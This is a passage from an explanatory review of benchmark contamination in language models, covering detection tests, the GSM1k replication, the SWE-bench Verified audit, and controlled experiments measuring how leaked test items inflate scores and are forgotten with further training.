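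Several of these tests can miss leaked items that have been translated. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small models on Arabic versions of MMLU test questions, which raised all four models' scores on the English originals. A probability test run in English identified the leaked questions no better than chance. A version of the hidden-option test gave a clear signal for Llama but not a consistent one for the other three. Abbas and colleagues suggest checking whether a model gives the same answer in English, Arabic and French. Agreement increased after the fine-tuning in most cases, but a model that can answer a question without having seen it would also give the same answer in each language.

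Memorization tests check what a model has trained on, so none of them can detect adaptive overfitting. In the earlier example, the model that the team published as the best of 200 versions would pass them all. Tests that use probabilities also often can't be run on closed models, because their developers may show only the finished answer.

### Items from before and after a training cutoff

Date comparisons need only the model's answers and its training cutoff date from the developer. They suit sources that keep producing dated items, such as programming contests. A sharp fall in accuracy on problems published after the cutoff suggests that leaks helped the model on the older ones.

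The newer problems could also just be harder. Testing models with different training cutoffs helps to separate the two explanations. If one model's training data ends in January and another's in July, and both do worse on problems from March onwards, those problems are probably harder. If each model's accuracy falls only after its own cutoff, leaks are the better explanation.

The method has several weaknesses. A cutoff date may apply only to pretraining, while later fine-tuning adds newer material. Some new contest problems are reworked versions of old ones, which would hide part of the effect. A date comparison also can't cleanly separate contamination from adaptive overfitting. If the developer used older problems to choose between versions of the model, the chosen version will tend to do better on them even if none leaked.

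### GSM1k, a fresh arithmetic test

GSM1k is the closest language-model equivalent of the ImageNet replication, which Zhang and colleagues name as a major inspiration. They wanted a new version of GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Scale AI, where they worked, paid people to write new problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8k problems and had to write an original one that took a given number of steps to solve.

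The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second group solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded every problem where the two answers differed. A further quality check left 1,375. The researchers then removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k, because big numbers are harder for language models. The final set has 1,205 problems.

Zhang and colleagues checked in several ways that the two tests were equally difficult:

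- Nineteen people tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in groups of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8k and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier.
- Two language models whose training data predate GSM8k scored about the same on both sets.

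The last check adds little because one of the two models, GPT-2, solved too few problems to show whether the old and new ones differed in difficulty. Its largest version solved 0.9% of the old problems and 0.7% of the new ones.

The researchers tested about 60 models between April and July 2024, so the results do not cover later models. The standard prompt showed each model five solved problems from GSM8k's training set. In a second round, the prompt used examples from another source.

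| Model | GSM8k | GSM1k | Drop (points) | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.2% | 44.8% | 5.4 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April 2024) | 89.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |

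The largest drop with the standard prompt was 8.0 points. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a figure of up to 13% from this study, but that does not match its results. Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did worse on the new problems across nearly all sizes and versions. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, showed no drop.

Every model lost 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, which suggested harder images, but losses on GSM1k varied widely between models given the same problems. Phi-2 and Llama-2-70B both solved about 56% of GSM8k, but Phi-2 lost 6.3 points on the new problems and Llama-2-70B lost 0.8. Harder problems should have lowered the scores of two equally accurate models by similar amounts. The contrast also held with the second prompt, where Phi-2 lost 3.4 points and Llama-2-70B gained 1.3.

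The result for any single model is less certain. The standard error of a drop is about two points for a model of middling accuracy and one point for a model near 90%. The drop also depends a good deal on the prompt, as the figures for Llama-3-8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro show. With a different prompt, the mathematical model DeepSeek-Math went from scoring three points higher on the new problems than on GSM8k to scoring six points lower. The change also raised its GSM8k accuracy from 19% to 76%, so the standard prompt seems to have tested mainly whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format.

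A model whose score does not drop on new problems may still have trained on GSM8k. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developers of the strongest models may have been more careful about leaks, or that these models may be good enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones. The researchers favour the second explanation because it seems unlikely that Mistral would have protected only its largest model.

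The formula for memorized items, $s(1-p)$, supports this view. A model that solves 92% of new problems gains only 0.8 points from memorizing a tenth of the test, too little for a comparison of this size to detect. By the same formula, Yi-6B-Chat would need to have memorized about 12% of the test to drop 8.0 points, and Math-Shepherd would need to have memorized 29% to drop 7.2 points. These estimates assume that memorization caused the whole drop and that the two tests are equally hard.

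Zhang and colleagues also point out that the models with large drops can still do arithmetic. Although its GSM8k score overstated its ability, Phi-2 solved just over half of the new problems, not far behind Llama-2-70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

### Why memorization explains only part of the drop

A drop on fresh items includes the effects of both contamination and adaptive overfitting. To test for contamination, Zhang and colleagues measured how probable each model found the text of the GSM8k test set. For a text of $c$ characters divided into tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, they calculated

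$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the text before it. They divided by the number of characters because models break text into tokens of different lengths.

Models that assigned the test set a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orderings, and a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 3% of the time. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, but the detailed analysis gives it as the correlation itself.) Neither harder problems nor choosing models by score would obviously produce this relationship, so it suggests that some models had partly memorized the test.

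The correlation is weak, though, and several models do not fit it. Mixtral-8x22B assigned the test set the lowest probability of any model, and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their drops were 2.0 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning can evidently change these probabilities a great deal without changing the drop much.

Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test set a relatively low probability. Its developers had trained it using a second model that rated each step of a solution. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these ratings may have passed on information about how to solve GSM8k problems, even if the problems were never in the training data.

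The Llemma models, by contrast, assigned high probability to the GSM8k test set, but their scores barely dropped on GSM1k. Llemma's developers published its training data and reported that it contained a very small number of GSM8k problems, which they found had not inflated the score. The GSM1k result supports that finding, so a few leaked items can leave a score almost unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked items are probably not the full explanation. They suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or used benchmark scores to decide which version of a model to release (score-guided selection). The researchers planned to publish GSM1k by June 2025. Once published, it can no longer serve as a fresh test for models trained on later crawls.

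### Contamination defined by its effect

Dekoninck and colleagues respond to the uncertainty about causes by redefining contamination. They argue that huge training sets almost always contain some test items, so finding one is weak evidence that a score is misleading. They call a model contaminated if it does significantly better on a benchmark than its results on a similar benchmark would predict, whatever the reason.

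The prediction comes from other models. To test a model $M$ on a benchmark $D$, Dekoninck and colleagues take a similar reference benchmark $D_{\text{ref}}$ and score about 20 other models on both. These scores provide a function $H$ that converts a score on $D_{\text{ref}}$ into the expected score on $D$, which corrects for any difference in difficulty. The estimated contamination is

$$\delta = S_D(M) - H\big(S_{D_{\text{ref}}}(M)\big),$$

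where $S$ is a model's score. In the paper's example, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. Other models suggest that it should then score 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, so $\delta$ is 35 points.

The choice of reference benchmark determines what the test can detect. A reworded copy of the original items reveals memorization of their exact wording. New items of the same kind, such as those in GSM1k, reveal memorization of particular questions. A different benchmark for the same task reveals skills that work only on the original benchmark's format.

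In the main set of 20 models, Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant dependence on exact wording. On new items of the same kind, three models scored lower than expected:

- Mistral-7B had estimated inflation of 8.3 points on GSM8k and 3.1 points on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning.
- Llama-3-70B had 6.6 points on ARC, a set of science questions.
- Llama-2-70B's instruction-tuned version had 3.4 points on HellaSwag, where Meta, its developer, had also reported contamination.

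Outside that set, Yi-34B had about six points on both ARC and HellaSwag.

The results for Mistral-7B on GSM8k depend heavily on which new problems are used for comparison. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. People wrote their GSM1k problems, whereas Dekoninck and colleagues used problems generated by GPT-4 Turbo. The two methods also correct for difficulty in different ways.

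Comparisons with a different benchmark are even harder to interpret. Using another mathematics test, MathQA, as the reference, the researchers estimated that Phi-2's GSM8k score was inflated by 36 points. But models can write out their reasoning on GSM8k, while on MathQA they must choose an option immediately. The researchers suspect that this difference, combined with Phi-2's small size and training in reasoning, explains most of the gap, so the 36 points should not be read as evidence of leaked items.

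The definition also covers adaptive overfitting. Dekoninck and colleagues tested the three highest-ranked 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard and estimated that each one's GSM8k score was inflated by about nine points. They suggest that selection may be responsible, because the leaderboard lists thousands of models and many developers use benchmark scores to decide how to merge existing models into new ones. A result like this is a reason to distrust a ranking, but it doesn't show whether the developer needs to clean the training data or stop tuning on the test.

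The method also misses inflation that all the models share, because it compares them with one another. If every model gained five points from the same leak, the expected score would include those five points and $\delta$ would be zero.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected from the original SWE-bench in 2024. A model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. It gave two reasons. Models had seen some of the solutions, which raises scores, and many of the hidden tests were faulty, which lowers them.

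Part of the evidence of exposure came from GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter that was not clearly specified in the bug report. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct detail that the parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the project.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the official fix and up to 15 turns to draw out details. One automated judge rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced specific details of some tasks.

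The published examples are not equally convincing. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini produced the bug report almost word for word, together with the exact fix and its line numbers. It is hard to see how it could have done this without training on the task. Claude quoted several lines of code and a comment exactly, but the fix had deleted these lines, so Claude could have learned them from an ordinary copy of the project from before the fix.

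OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, or how much exposure raised any score. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are worth 6.2 points, but the inflation in its score could be smaller or larger, because it may have solved some of those tasks without memorization and may have relied on memorization for others outside the 31. OpenAI's claim that progress on the benchmark increasingly reflects exposure is plausible, but the published evidence does not establish it.

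OpenAI found the faulty tests in a separate review of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some hidden tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name that was not in the bug report, and others checked for features beyond those requested in the report. These faults lower scores because the tests reject correct solutions.

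By this count, about 82 of the 500 tasks have serious faults. A model with no earlier exposure to the benchmark that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was already 80.9%. Near that limit, exposure can greatly affect a score, because a model that has memorized a required function name passes a test that an equally capable model would fail by choosing a different name.

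OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning had produced fewer and weaker signs that models had seen the tasks, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Leading models went from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% in eight months. More capable models, leaked tasks and tuning against the benchmark could each have contributed to that rise, but the scores alone do not show how much. OpenAI has since audited SWE-bench Pro for flaws as well.

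## How much leaked items raise scores: controlled experiments, 2022 to 2026

In controlled experiments, researchers add a known number of copies of some test items to a training corpus, train a model on it, and measure how much the copies raise its score. This isolates the effect of the leak, which comparisons between released models cannot fully separate from other differences between test items, prompts and developers' methods. The effect varies widely. In one series of experiments, 144 copies of each question raised a small model's accuracy on those questions by 54 points. For another model of the same size, the effect of 144 copies disappeared after enough further training on other text.

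### Planting copies in a training corpus

The effect of a leak is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have had without the leak. Researchers can estimate the second score by training another model on the same corpus without the planted items. Or they can split the test items into two groups at random, plant one group in the training data, and compare the model's accuracy on the two groups. Because the split is random, any difference in difficulty between the groups is due to chance. OpenAI's comparison of flagged and unflagged items for GPT-3 did not use randomly assigned groups.

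Suppose a model answers 50% of the held-out items correctly and 65% of the planted ones. If a third of a test leaked in this way, the total score would rise by five points. The earlier formula for memorized items, $s(1-p)$, also gives an estimate of how many planted items the model memorized. With $p$ at 50%, a 15-point gain on them means it memorized 30%.

### Storing an answer without using it

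A model may store an answer and still fail to use it on the test. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, introduced separate measures of storing an answer (memorization) and using it (exploitation). They trained BERT, a Google language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on Wikipedia text mixed with labelled sentences from SST-5, a sentiment test with five possible labels. They then fine-tuned it on SST-5's ordinary training examples. Memorization is how much better the model fills in the hidden labels of these planted sentences than of held-out ones before fine-tuning. Exploitation is how much better it classifies the planted sentences than the held-out ones after fine-tuning.

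With 200 copies and 60 million tokens of Wikipedia, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies and 600 million tokens, memorization was still 15 points, but exploitation was less than one point. When Magar and Schwartz planted the sentences early in training, however, exploitation was higher than memorization, so a model can benefit from a label that it does not reliably reproduce. Testing for memorized text can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives when used to detect inflated scores.

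In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) planted copies of test items either with or without the correct answers. Only the copies with answers significantly improved performance.

### More copies, larger models and more text

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues measured how these effects change with scale in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* They trained models with up to 1.6 billion parameters on educational web pages and planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Each question went in separately, with its correct answer, at random places in the corpus. Some questions appeared 4 times, others 12, 36 or 144 times, and 10,000 did not appear at all. (The results table gives the third level as 32 copies.)

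Benchmarks often contain near-copies of their own questions, so a planted question could have revealed the answer to a held-out one. To prevent this, the researchers first removed thousands of such questions. They then checked the result with a model that had memorized nearly all its planted questions. Memorizing thousands of answers had not noticeably improved its performance on new questions, since it scored 42.2% on the held-out ones and a clean model scored 41.9%.

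How much text a model trains on relative to its size turned out to be crucial. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling law, named after a model from 2022, developers with a fixed amount of computing power should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is the compute-optimal amount. Models trained on that amount gave these results:

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 36 copies | 144 copies |
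|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 80.7% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 89.2% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 91.9% | 95.4% |

By the formula above, the smallest model memorized about 10% of the questions from four copies, and the largest memorized about 32%. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add up to three points under these conditions. In their preliminary experiments, one copy often changed the score by one or two points, about the size of the margin of error. For the 774-million-parameter model, one copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.003% of the training text.

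In the table, the larger models also trained on more text. When the researchers fixed the amount of text at 7 billion tokens, the benefit of four copies rose from 5 points for the smallest model to 20 points for the largest. When they fixed the model size at 124 million parameters and added text, the benefit shrank. Twelve copies added 18 points at twice the compute-optimal amount of text and nothing measurable at 15 times.

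### How further training erases a leak

Bordt and colleagues traced the shrinking benefit to forgetting. They trained a 124-million-parameter model on its compute-optimal amount of text, about 2.5 billion tokens, and planted all the copies of the questions in the next 2.5 billion. They then continued training on clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the planted questions at every level of repetition. After 12.5 billion tokens, five times the compute-optimal amount, it did no better even on questions that had appeared 144 times.

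The advantage disappeared only when the later text was new, and part of it remained when the researchers instead trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The copies also raised scores most when they were spread evenly through training, which is probably closer to a real leak than a single burst. The result for 144 copies may therefore overstate how easily a model would forget copies scattered across a web crawl.

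A larger model also forgot. Bordt and colleagues took a publicly released, partly trained version of OLMo-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, and trained it on four copies of each question from four benchmarks, which raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. They then resumed ordinary training for 13% of the remaining steps, and 87% of the gain disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, the score no longer differed significantly from the clean model's, while about two points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA. OLMo-7B has 5.9 times as many parameters as the version with about 1 billion, and it needed about 5.9 times as much text to forget.

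Part of the explanation is weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If step $i$ has learning rate $\gamma_i$ and the decay setting is $\lambda$, the direct contribution of an update made at step $t_1$ has shrunk by step $t_2$ to a fraction

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda)$$

of its original size. For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, about 5% would remain after 100,000 steps. An early update can still have indirect effects, because it influences every later one. But when Bordt and colleagues tried four decay settings on the small model, it always forgot the planted questions faster than this fraction shrank.

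They used the fraction to estimate forgetting in models too expensive to experiment on. By this measure, OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data by the end of training, and Meta's Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10%. The Llama estimate assumes a decay setting of 0.1, and it is little evidence of whether the model forgot the other 90%.

### A test that requires written solutions

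In a multiple-choice test, a model only has to prefer the right option to a few wrong ones, so a slight trace of a memorized answer may be enough. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (first circulated as *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied MATH, a benchmark of competition problems where the model must write out its answer. MATH has 5,000 test items with full solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in all.

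The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on the compute-optimal amount of web text. The corpora contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, and the researchers trained one model for each combination of model size and number of copies. This design is cleaner than repeating different test items different numbers of times in one corpus, but it takes far more compute, which kept the models small. With only one model per combination, the results don't show how much scores vary by chance between training runs.

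Models trained with up to 10 replicas of the test set scored about the same as models trained with none. With about 100 replicas, scores rose almost to the maximum. One hundred replicas is a large amount of text, about 140 million tokens, which is a fifth of the smallest model's training budget and 2% of the largest model's.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded some problems while keeping the numbers, and gave others new numbers while keeping the wording. At every dose they report, accuracy fell to between 0.00% and 0.04%, or at most two of the 5,000 problems, which is where the clean models scored. The models had memorized particular strings of text and had not learned to solve the problems. Models this small can solve hardly any MATH problems without a leak, so the experiment can't show what happens when a model combines a memorized solution with some real ability.

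The researchers also found that widely used scoring software marked only about 70% of MATH's official solutions as correct, so a model that reproduced every solution perfectly would have scored about 70%. They worked with the software's developers to fix the fault.

### How one replica can lower the loss but not raise the score

A model can learn from a leak and still score zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured the loss on the official solutions, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each correct next token. A lower loss means the model gives the solution a higher probability. Loss fell steadily as replicas were added, including at doses that did not change the score.

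Suppose one replica raises the probability of a correct token from 3% to 5%. The loss on that token falls by about half a unit, but if some other token has a probability of 20%, the model will still write that one. To reproduce a solution, the model must get every token right in sequence. A typical MATH item, including its problem text, has about 280 tokens. A model that is right 99% of the time at each token would produce 280 tokens without an error only 6% of the time. At 99.9% per token, it would succeed 76% of the time. A small improvement in the loss can therefore produce a large jump in the score once errors are rare enough.

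The researchers draw a more striking conclusion from the loss. For each number of replicas $R$, they fitted the curve

$$L(C, R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\,C^{-\alpha(R)},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used in training. The term $E(R)$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power. It was 3.594 without replicas and 0.0347 with 316. With just one replica, almost every model already had a loss below 3.594. If the curves hold at any scale, one replica is worth more than an infinite amount of clean training.

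The condition is doubtful. A loss of 3.594 means that the model gives correct tokens an average probability of less than 3% (a geometric mean). Some model trained on clean web text could very probably do better on mathematical writing, and the estimate comes from only five small models. The models may also have learned from one replica how MATH solutions are usually written, which would lower the loss on new MATH problems too. The loss did fall, but we can't assume that the whole fall comes from memorizing particular answers.

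### Further training, temperature and answer length

Training on more fresh text weakened the effect here as well. Clean models became better at predicting MATH solutions as they trained for longer, while heavily contaminated ones became worse. More text began to hurt at 32 replicas for the 34-million-parameter model and at one replica for the 93-million-parameter model. The larger model trained on more text at each stage, so the same number of replicas made up a smaller share of its data.

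Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the loss on the test solutions for models trained on fewer than 10 replicas of the test set and raised it for models trained on more. But when Schaeffer and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on problems with new numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. Fine-tuning apparently made the contaminated models better at the task while weakening their memory of the test. A developer who saw only the ordinary test results could mistake the higher loss for a sign that fine-tuning had damaged the model.

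Sampling temperature sets how randomly a model chooses each token. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Scores changed little up to a temperature of 0.56, but at 1 the score of a model with 1,000 replicas fell by a factor of 40, to about the level of a clean model. Randomness especially harms memorized solutions because one wrong token can lead the model away from the stored text, and this is more likely in a long solution. In the largest model with 316 replicas, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

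Schaeffer and colleagues describe this with a formula. In most of their models, the loss at position $t$ in a solution is close to $E + A t^{-\alpha}$, because each token becomes easier to predict as more of the solution appears before it. The probability of reproducing all $T$ tokens is then roughly

$$P(T) \approx \exp\!\left(-E(T-1) - \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right).$$

If $E$ is above zero, the probability of reproducing a solution falls exponentially with its length. An $E$ of 0.01 alone limits it to about 6% for 280 tokens and to less than 0.01% for 1,000. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is at most 1, the probability falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is above 1, the probability levels off above zero as length increases. With $A = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, for example, the model would reproduce a solution of any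 length at least 37% of the time. A higher temperature acts like a lower $\alpha$, so it can make a model deviate from a solution that it would reproduce reliably at temperature zero.

The researchers call high-temperature sampling a "truth serum", but their experiment supports that description only for models with almost no real ability at the task. Randomness can also spoil a solution that a model works out for itself, so to use temperature as a test for contamination, we would need to know how much a capable, uncontaminated model's score drops at high temperature.

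### Why the same leak can matter or not

The results so far seem to conflict. Four copies of a question can add 15 points, 144 copies can add nothing, and a single replica can lower the loss on a whole benchmark. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose that how much of a test a model memorizes depends on its capacity, measured by its number of parameters, and its incentive, meaning how much it can reduce its training loss by memorizing the test items.

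The training loss is an average over the whole corpus. If test items make up 2% of that corpus, storing them lowers the average noticeably. If they make up a millionth of it, storing them hardly helps, and the same weights can do more good by predicting other text. *The Contamination Paradox* therefore treats the share of training tokens that come from the benchmark as a dose, and relates a model's score to the dose and the model's size. If a benchmark has $b$ tokens and appears $R$ times in a corpus of $D$ tokens, the dose is

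$$\frac{Rb}{D}.$$

Bordt and colleagues increased the training text from 2 to 15 times the compute-optimal amount, which reduced the 12 copies' share of the text by a factor of 7.5. This smaller share explains why the benefit from the copies fell from 18 points to nothing measurable.

The dose of leaked text and the size of the model do not explain all the results. Four copies of the multiple-choice questions made up about 0.01% of the 774-million-parameter model's training text and raised its accuracy on those questions by 15 points. Ten copies of MATH made up about 0.2% of the 344-million-parameter model's training text, yet its score stayed near zero. The second model was less than half the size of the first, but the task probably mattered more, because the second model had to write complete solutions. Dose also does not explain why repeating old text erased less of the leak's effect than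 adding new text did, since both dilute the planted copies equally. Capacity may explain this, because a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens has less new material to store.

### Leaks introduced during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, so leaked items can make up a much larger share of the training text. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured the effect of such leaks on two released models, Mistral 7B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, using 2,048 new programming tasks. In each task, the model completes a database query or a Python function by choosing one of four values. For instance, a function might keep only the records above a threshold of 3, 5, 7 or 9. The right value for each task is recorded in a private list and can't be worked out from the task, so a model that has not seen the list should score 25% by guessing.

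Singh divided the tasks into two halves and trained two adapters for each model and programming language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to a finished model. Each record appeared 32 times in each of two formats. One adapter learned the private values for the first half, and the other those for the second. Every task therefore had one adapter trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in task difficulty could not explain the gap between their scores.

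| Model | Tasks | Not exposed | Exposed | Gain (points) | Gain after rewording | Gain after renaming fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Database queries | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B | Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Database queries | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All the gains were statistically significant, but they were modest for so many repetitions. By the earlier formula, the models could use between about 4% and 14% of the answers they had trained on. Singh also fixed the strength of each adapter and the sampling temperature, and different settings could have changed the gains. The larger model gained more on database queries and less on Python, so the results give no simple rule for how the effect changes with model size.

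The gains remained when the tasks were reworded, unlike those of the small MATH models. But every version of a task kept the same unique key, and the models had learned to connect that key with a value. An ordinary benchmark question has no such key. Singh's result shows that a model can use a leaked fact in a new context, but not how well a memorized exam answer carries over to a reworded question.

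Other fine-tuning experiments give mixed results on whether the gain from leaked questions depends on their exact wording. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares accuracy on original and paraphrased questions for Llama-2 models fine-tuned on known leaks. After correction for the same gap in a clean model, the fine-tuned models scored an average of 18.7 points higher on the original wording, so at least part of their gain depended on that wording. In *CleanScore* (2026), a deliberately contaminated model answered all 100 of its leaked science questions correctly, and still answered 98 correctly when the questions were reworded but the answer options were unchanged, so a test that rewords only the questions would miss the leak.

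Planted leaks can also fail to raise scores. One small model in the *CleanScore* experiments did 18 points worse on the leaked questions after training on them, while its accuracy on other questions rose by four points. In another experiment, accuracy on the leaked wording varied by 8 to 9 points across four training runs of the same model. Singh trained each adapter in *LeakScale* only once and acknowledges that the margins of error therefore leave out variation between runs.

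### Correcting a score with planted items

*Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers correct their own scores by deliberately adding some test items to the training data at known rates. The developer then knows for certain which of these items the model has seen, and can compare them with unseen items to measure how memorization affects the probabilities the model gives to text. The developer can use this to estimate whether the model has memorized any other test item.

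The correction also needs to predict whether the model would have answered a leaked item correctly without the leak. Wei and colleagues make this prediction from how well a second language model does on the item. Let $m_i$ be the estimated probability that item $i$ leaked, $c_i$ the predicted probability of a correct answer without a leak, and $y_i$ the actual result, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The corrected score is the average over all $n$ items:

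$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m_i c_i + (1-m_i)y_i\big].$$

If a model gets an item right, but the item has a 90% chance of having leaked and the model would have had a 40% chance of solving it without the leak, the item counts as $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.46$ of a correct answer.

To test this, Wei and colleagues used the Hubble models, which were trained in matching pairs. Both models in the pair they chose have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, about three times the compute-optimal amount. One model's training data also contained 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies of items from five benchmarks, so the other model's score shows what the first would have scored without the leak. They simulated 1,000 tests of 500 MMLU questions, 30% of them leaked, and measured each method's typical error in percentage points.

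| Leaked questions | No correction | Discounting memorized items | Second model's predictions only | Combined correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Easy, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| Medium, 64 or 256 copies | 10.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Hard, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 10.5 | 15.4 |

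The errors without correction show how much the leaks raised the scores. When the leaked questions were easy, the score barely changed, as the formula $s(1-p)$ predicts. When they were hard, the error was 29.2 points out of a possible 30, because the model went from failing almost all of these questions to answering almost all of them correctly.

The combined correction works well for heavy leaks that are unrelated to difficulty. When the leaked questions are easy, it does far more harm than good, probably because the second model underestimates how many of them the tested model could solve. When hard questions have leaked, removing the memorized items still leaves the score too high, because the remaining questions are easier. A developer who doesn't know which kinds of questions leaked therefore can't be sure the correction will help.

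Single copies caused little inflation, but they are also difficult to detect. The best of the simple methods rated a leaked MMLU question as more likely to have been memorized than a clean one only 56% of the time after one copy, compared with 79% after 16 copies and almost always after 64 or more.

Ten planted items were enough to calibrate the method's memorization estimate, but its predictions of correct answers needed several hundred. Planted Wikipedia passages often worked almost as well as items from the benchmark itself, so a developer could correct for leaks of a benchmark that wasn't in the planted set. But Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies. They also used the clean model's results for all the questions that hadn't leaked, which removed the random differences between training runs that a real developer would face.

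### From small models to frontier models

Most of the pretraining experiments used models with less than 2 billion parameters, and the largest used 8 billion. The leading models are much larger, and their developers train them on far more text. There are good reasons to expect leaks to matter less for them:

- The dose can be tiny. One replica of MATH in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens is about one ten-millionth of the text.
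- Many models train well beyond the compute-optimal amount. OLMo-7B used about 17 times that amount and Llama 3 70B more than 10 times, so they had a great deal of new text with which to overwrite a leak.
- A strong model has less to gain from memorizing items, because it could already solve most of them.

Each of these reasons has limits. In the experiments, the number of copies stayed fixed while the corpus grew, but a larger web crawl may also contain more copies. If both grow at the same rate, the copies make up the same share of the corpus. Bordt and colleagues found that benchmark questions with close matches in their 100-billion-token corpus usually had fewer than ten such matches. Removing duplicates from a larger corpus would reduce the number of copies, but reworded ones could remain.

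The largest models may not train long enough, relative to their size, to forget leaked items. If Llama 3 405B trained on the same 15 trillion tokens as the 70B version, it had less than twice its compute-optimal amount, while the small model needed five times its own to erase the effect of 144 copies. Forgetting also took proportionally more text as OLMo grew. The experiments on forgetting followed each leak with a long period of clean training, but a leak late in pretraining or during fine-tuning leaves little time for such training.

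Larger models also learn more from each copy. On the same text, four copies helped the 1.6-billion-parameter model four times as much as the smallest one. The Hubble results suggest that leaks still matter at 8 billion parameters and three times the compute-optimal amount of training data. With 30% of questions leaked, an error of 6.4 points means that 16 copies raised accuracy on those questions by about 21 points. Much larger models also retain some test items. OpenAI, for example, reported that released models recalled complete programming fixes.

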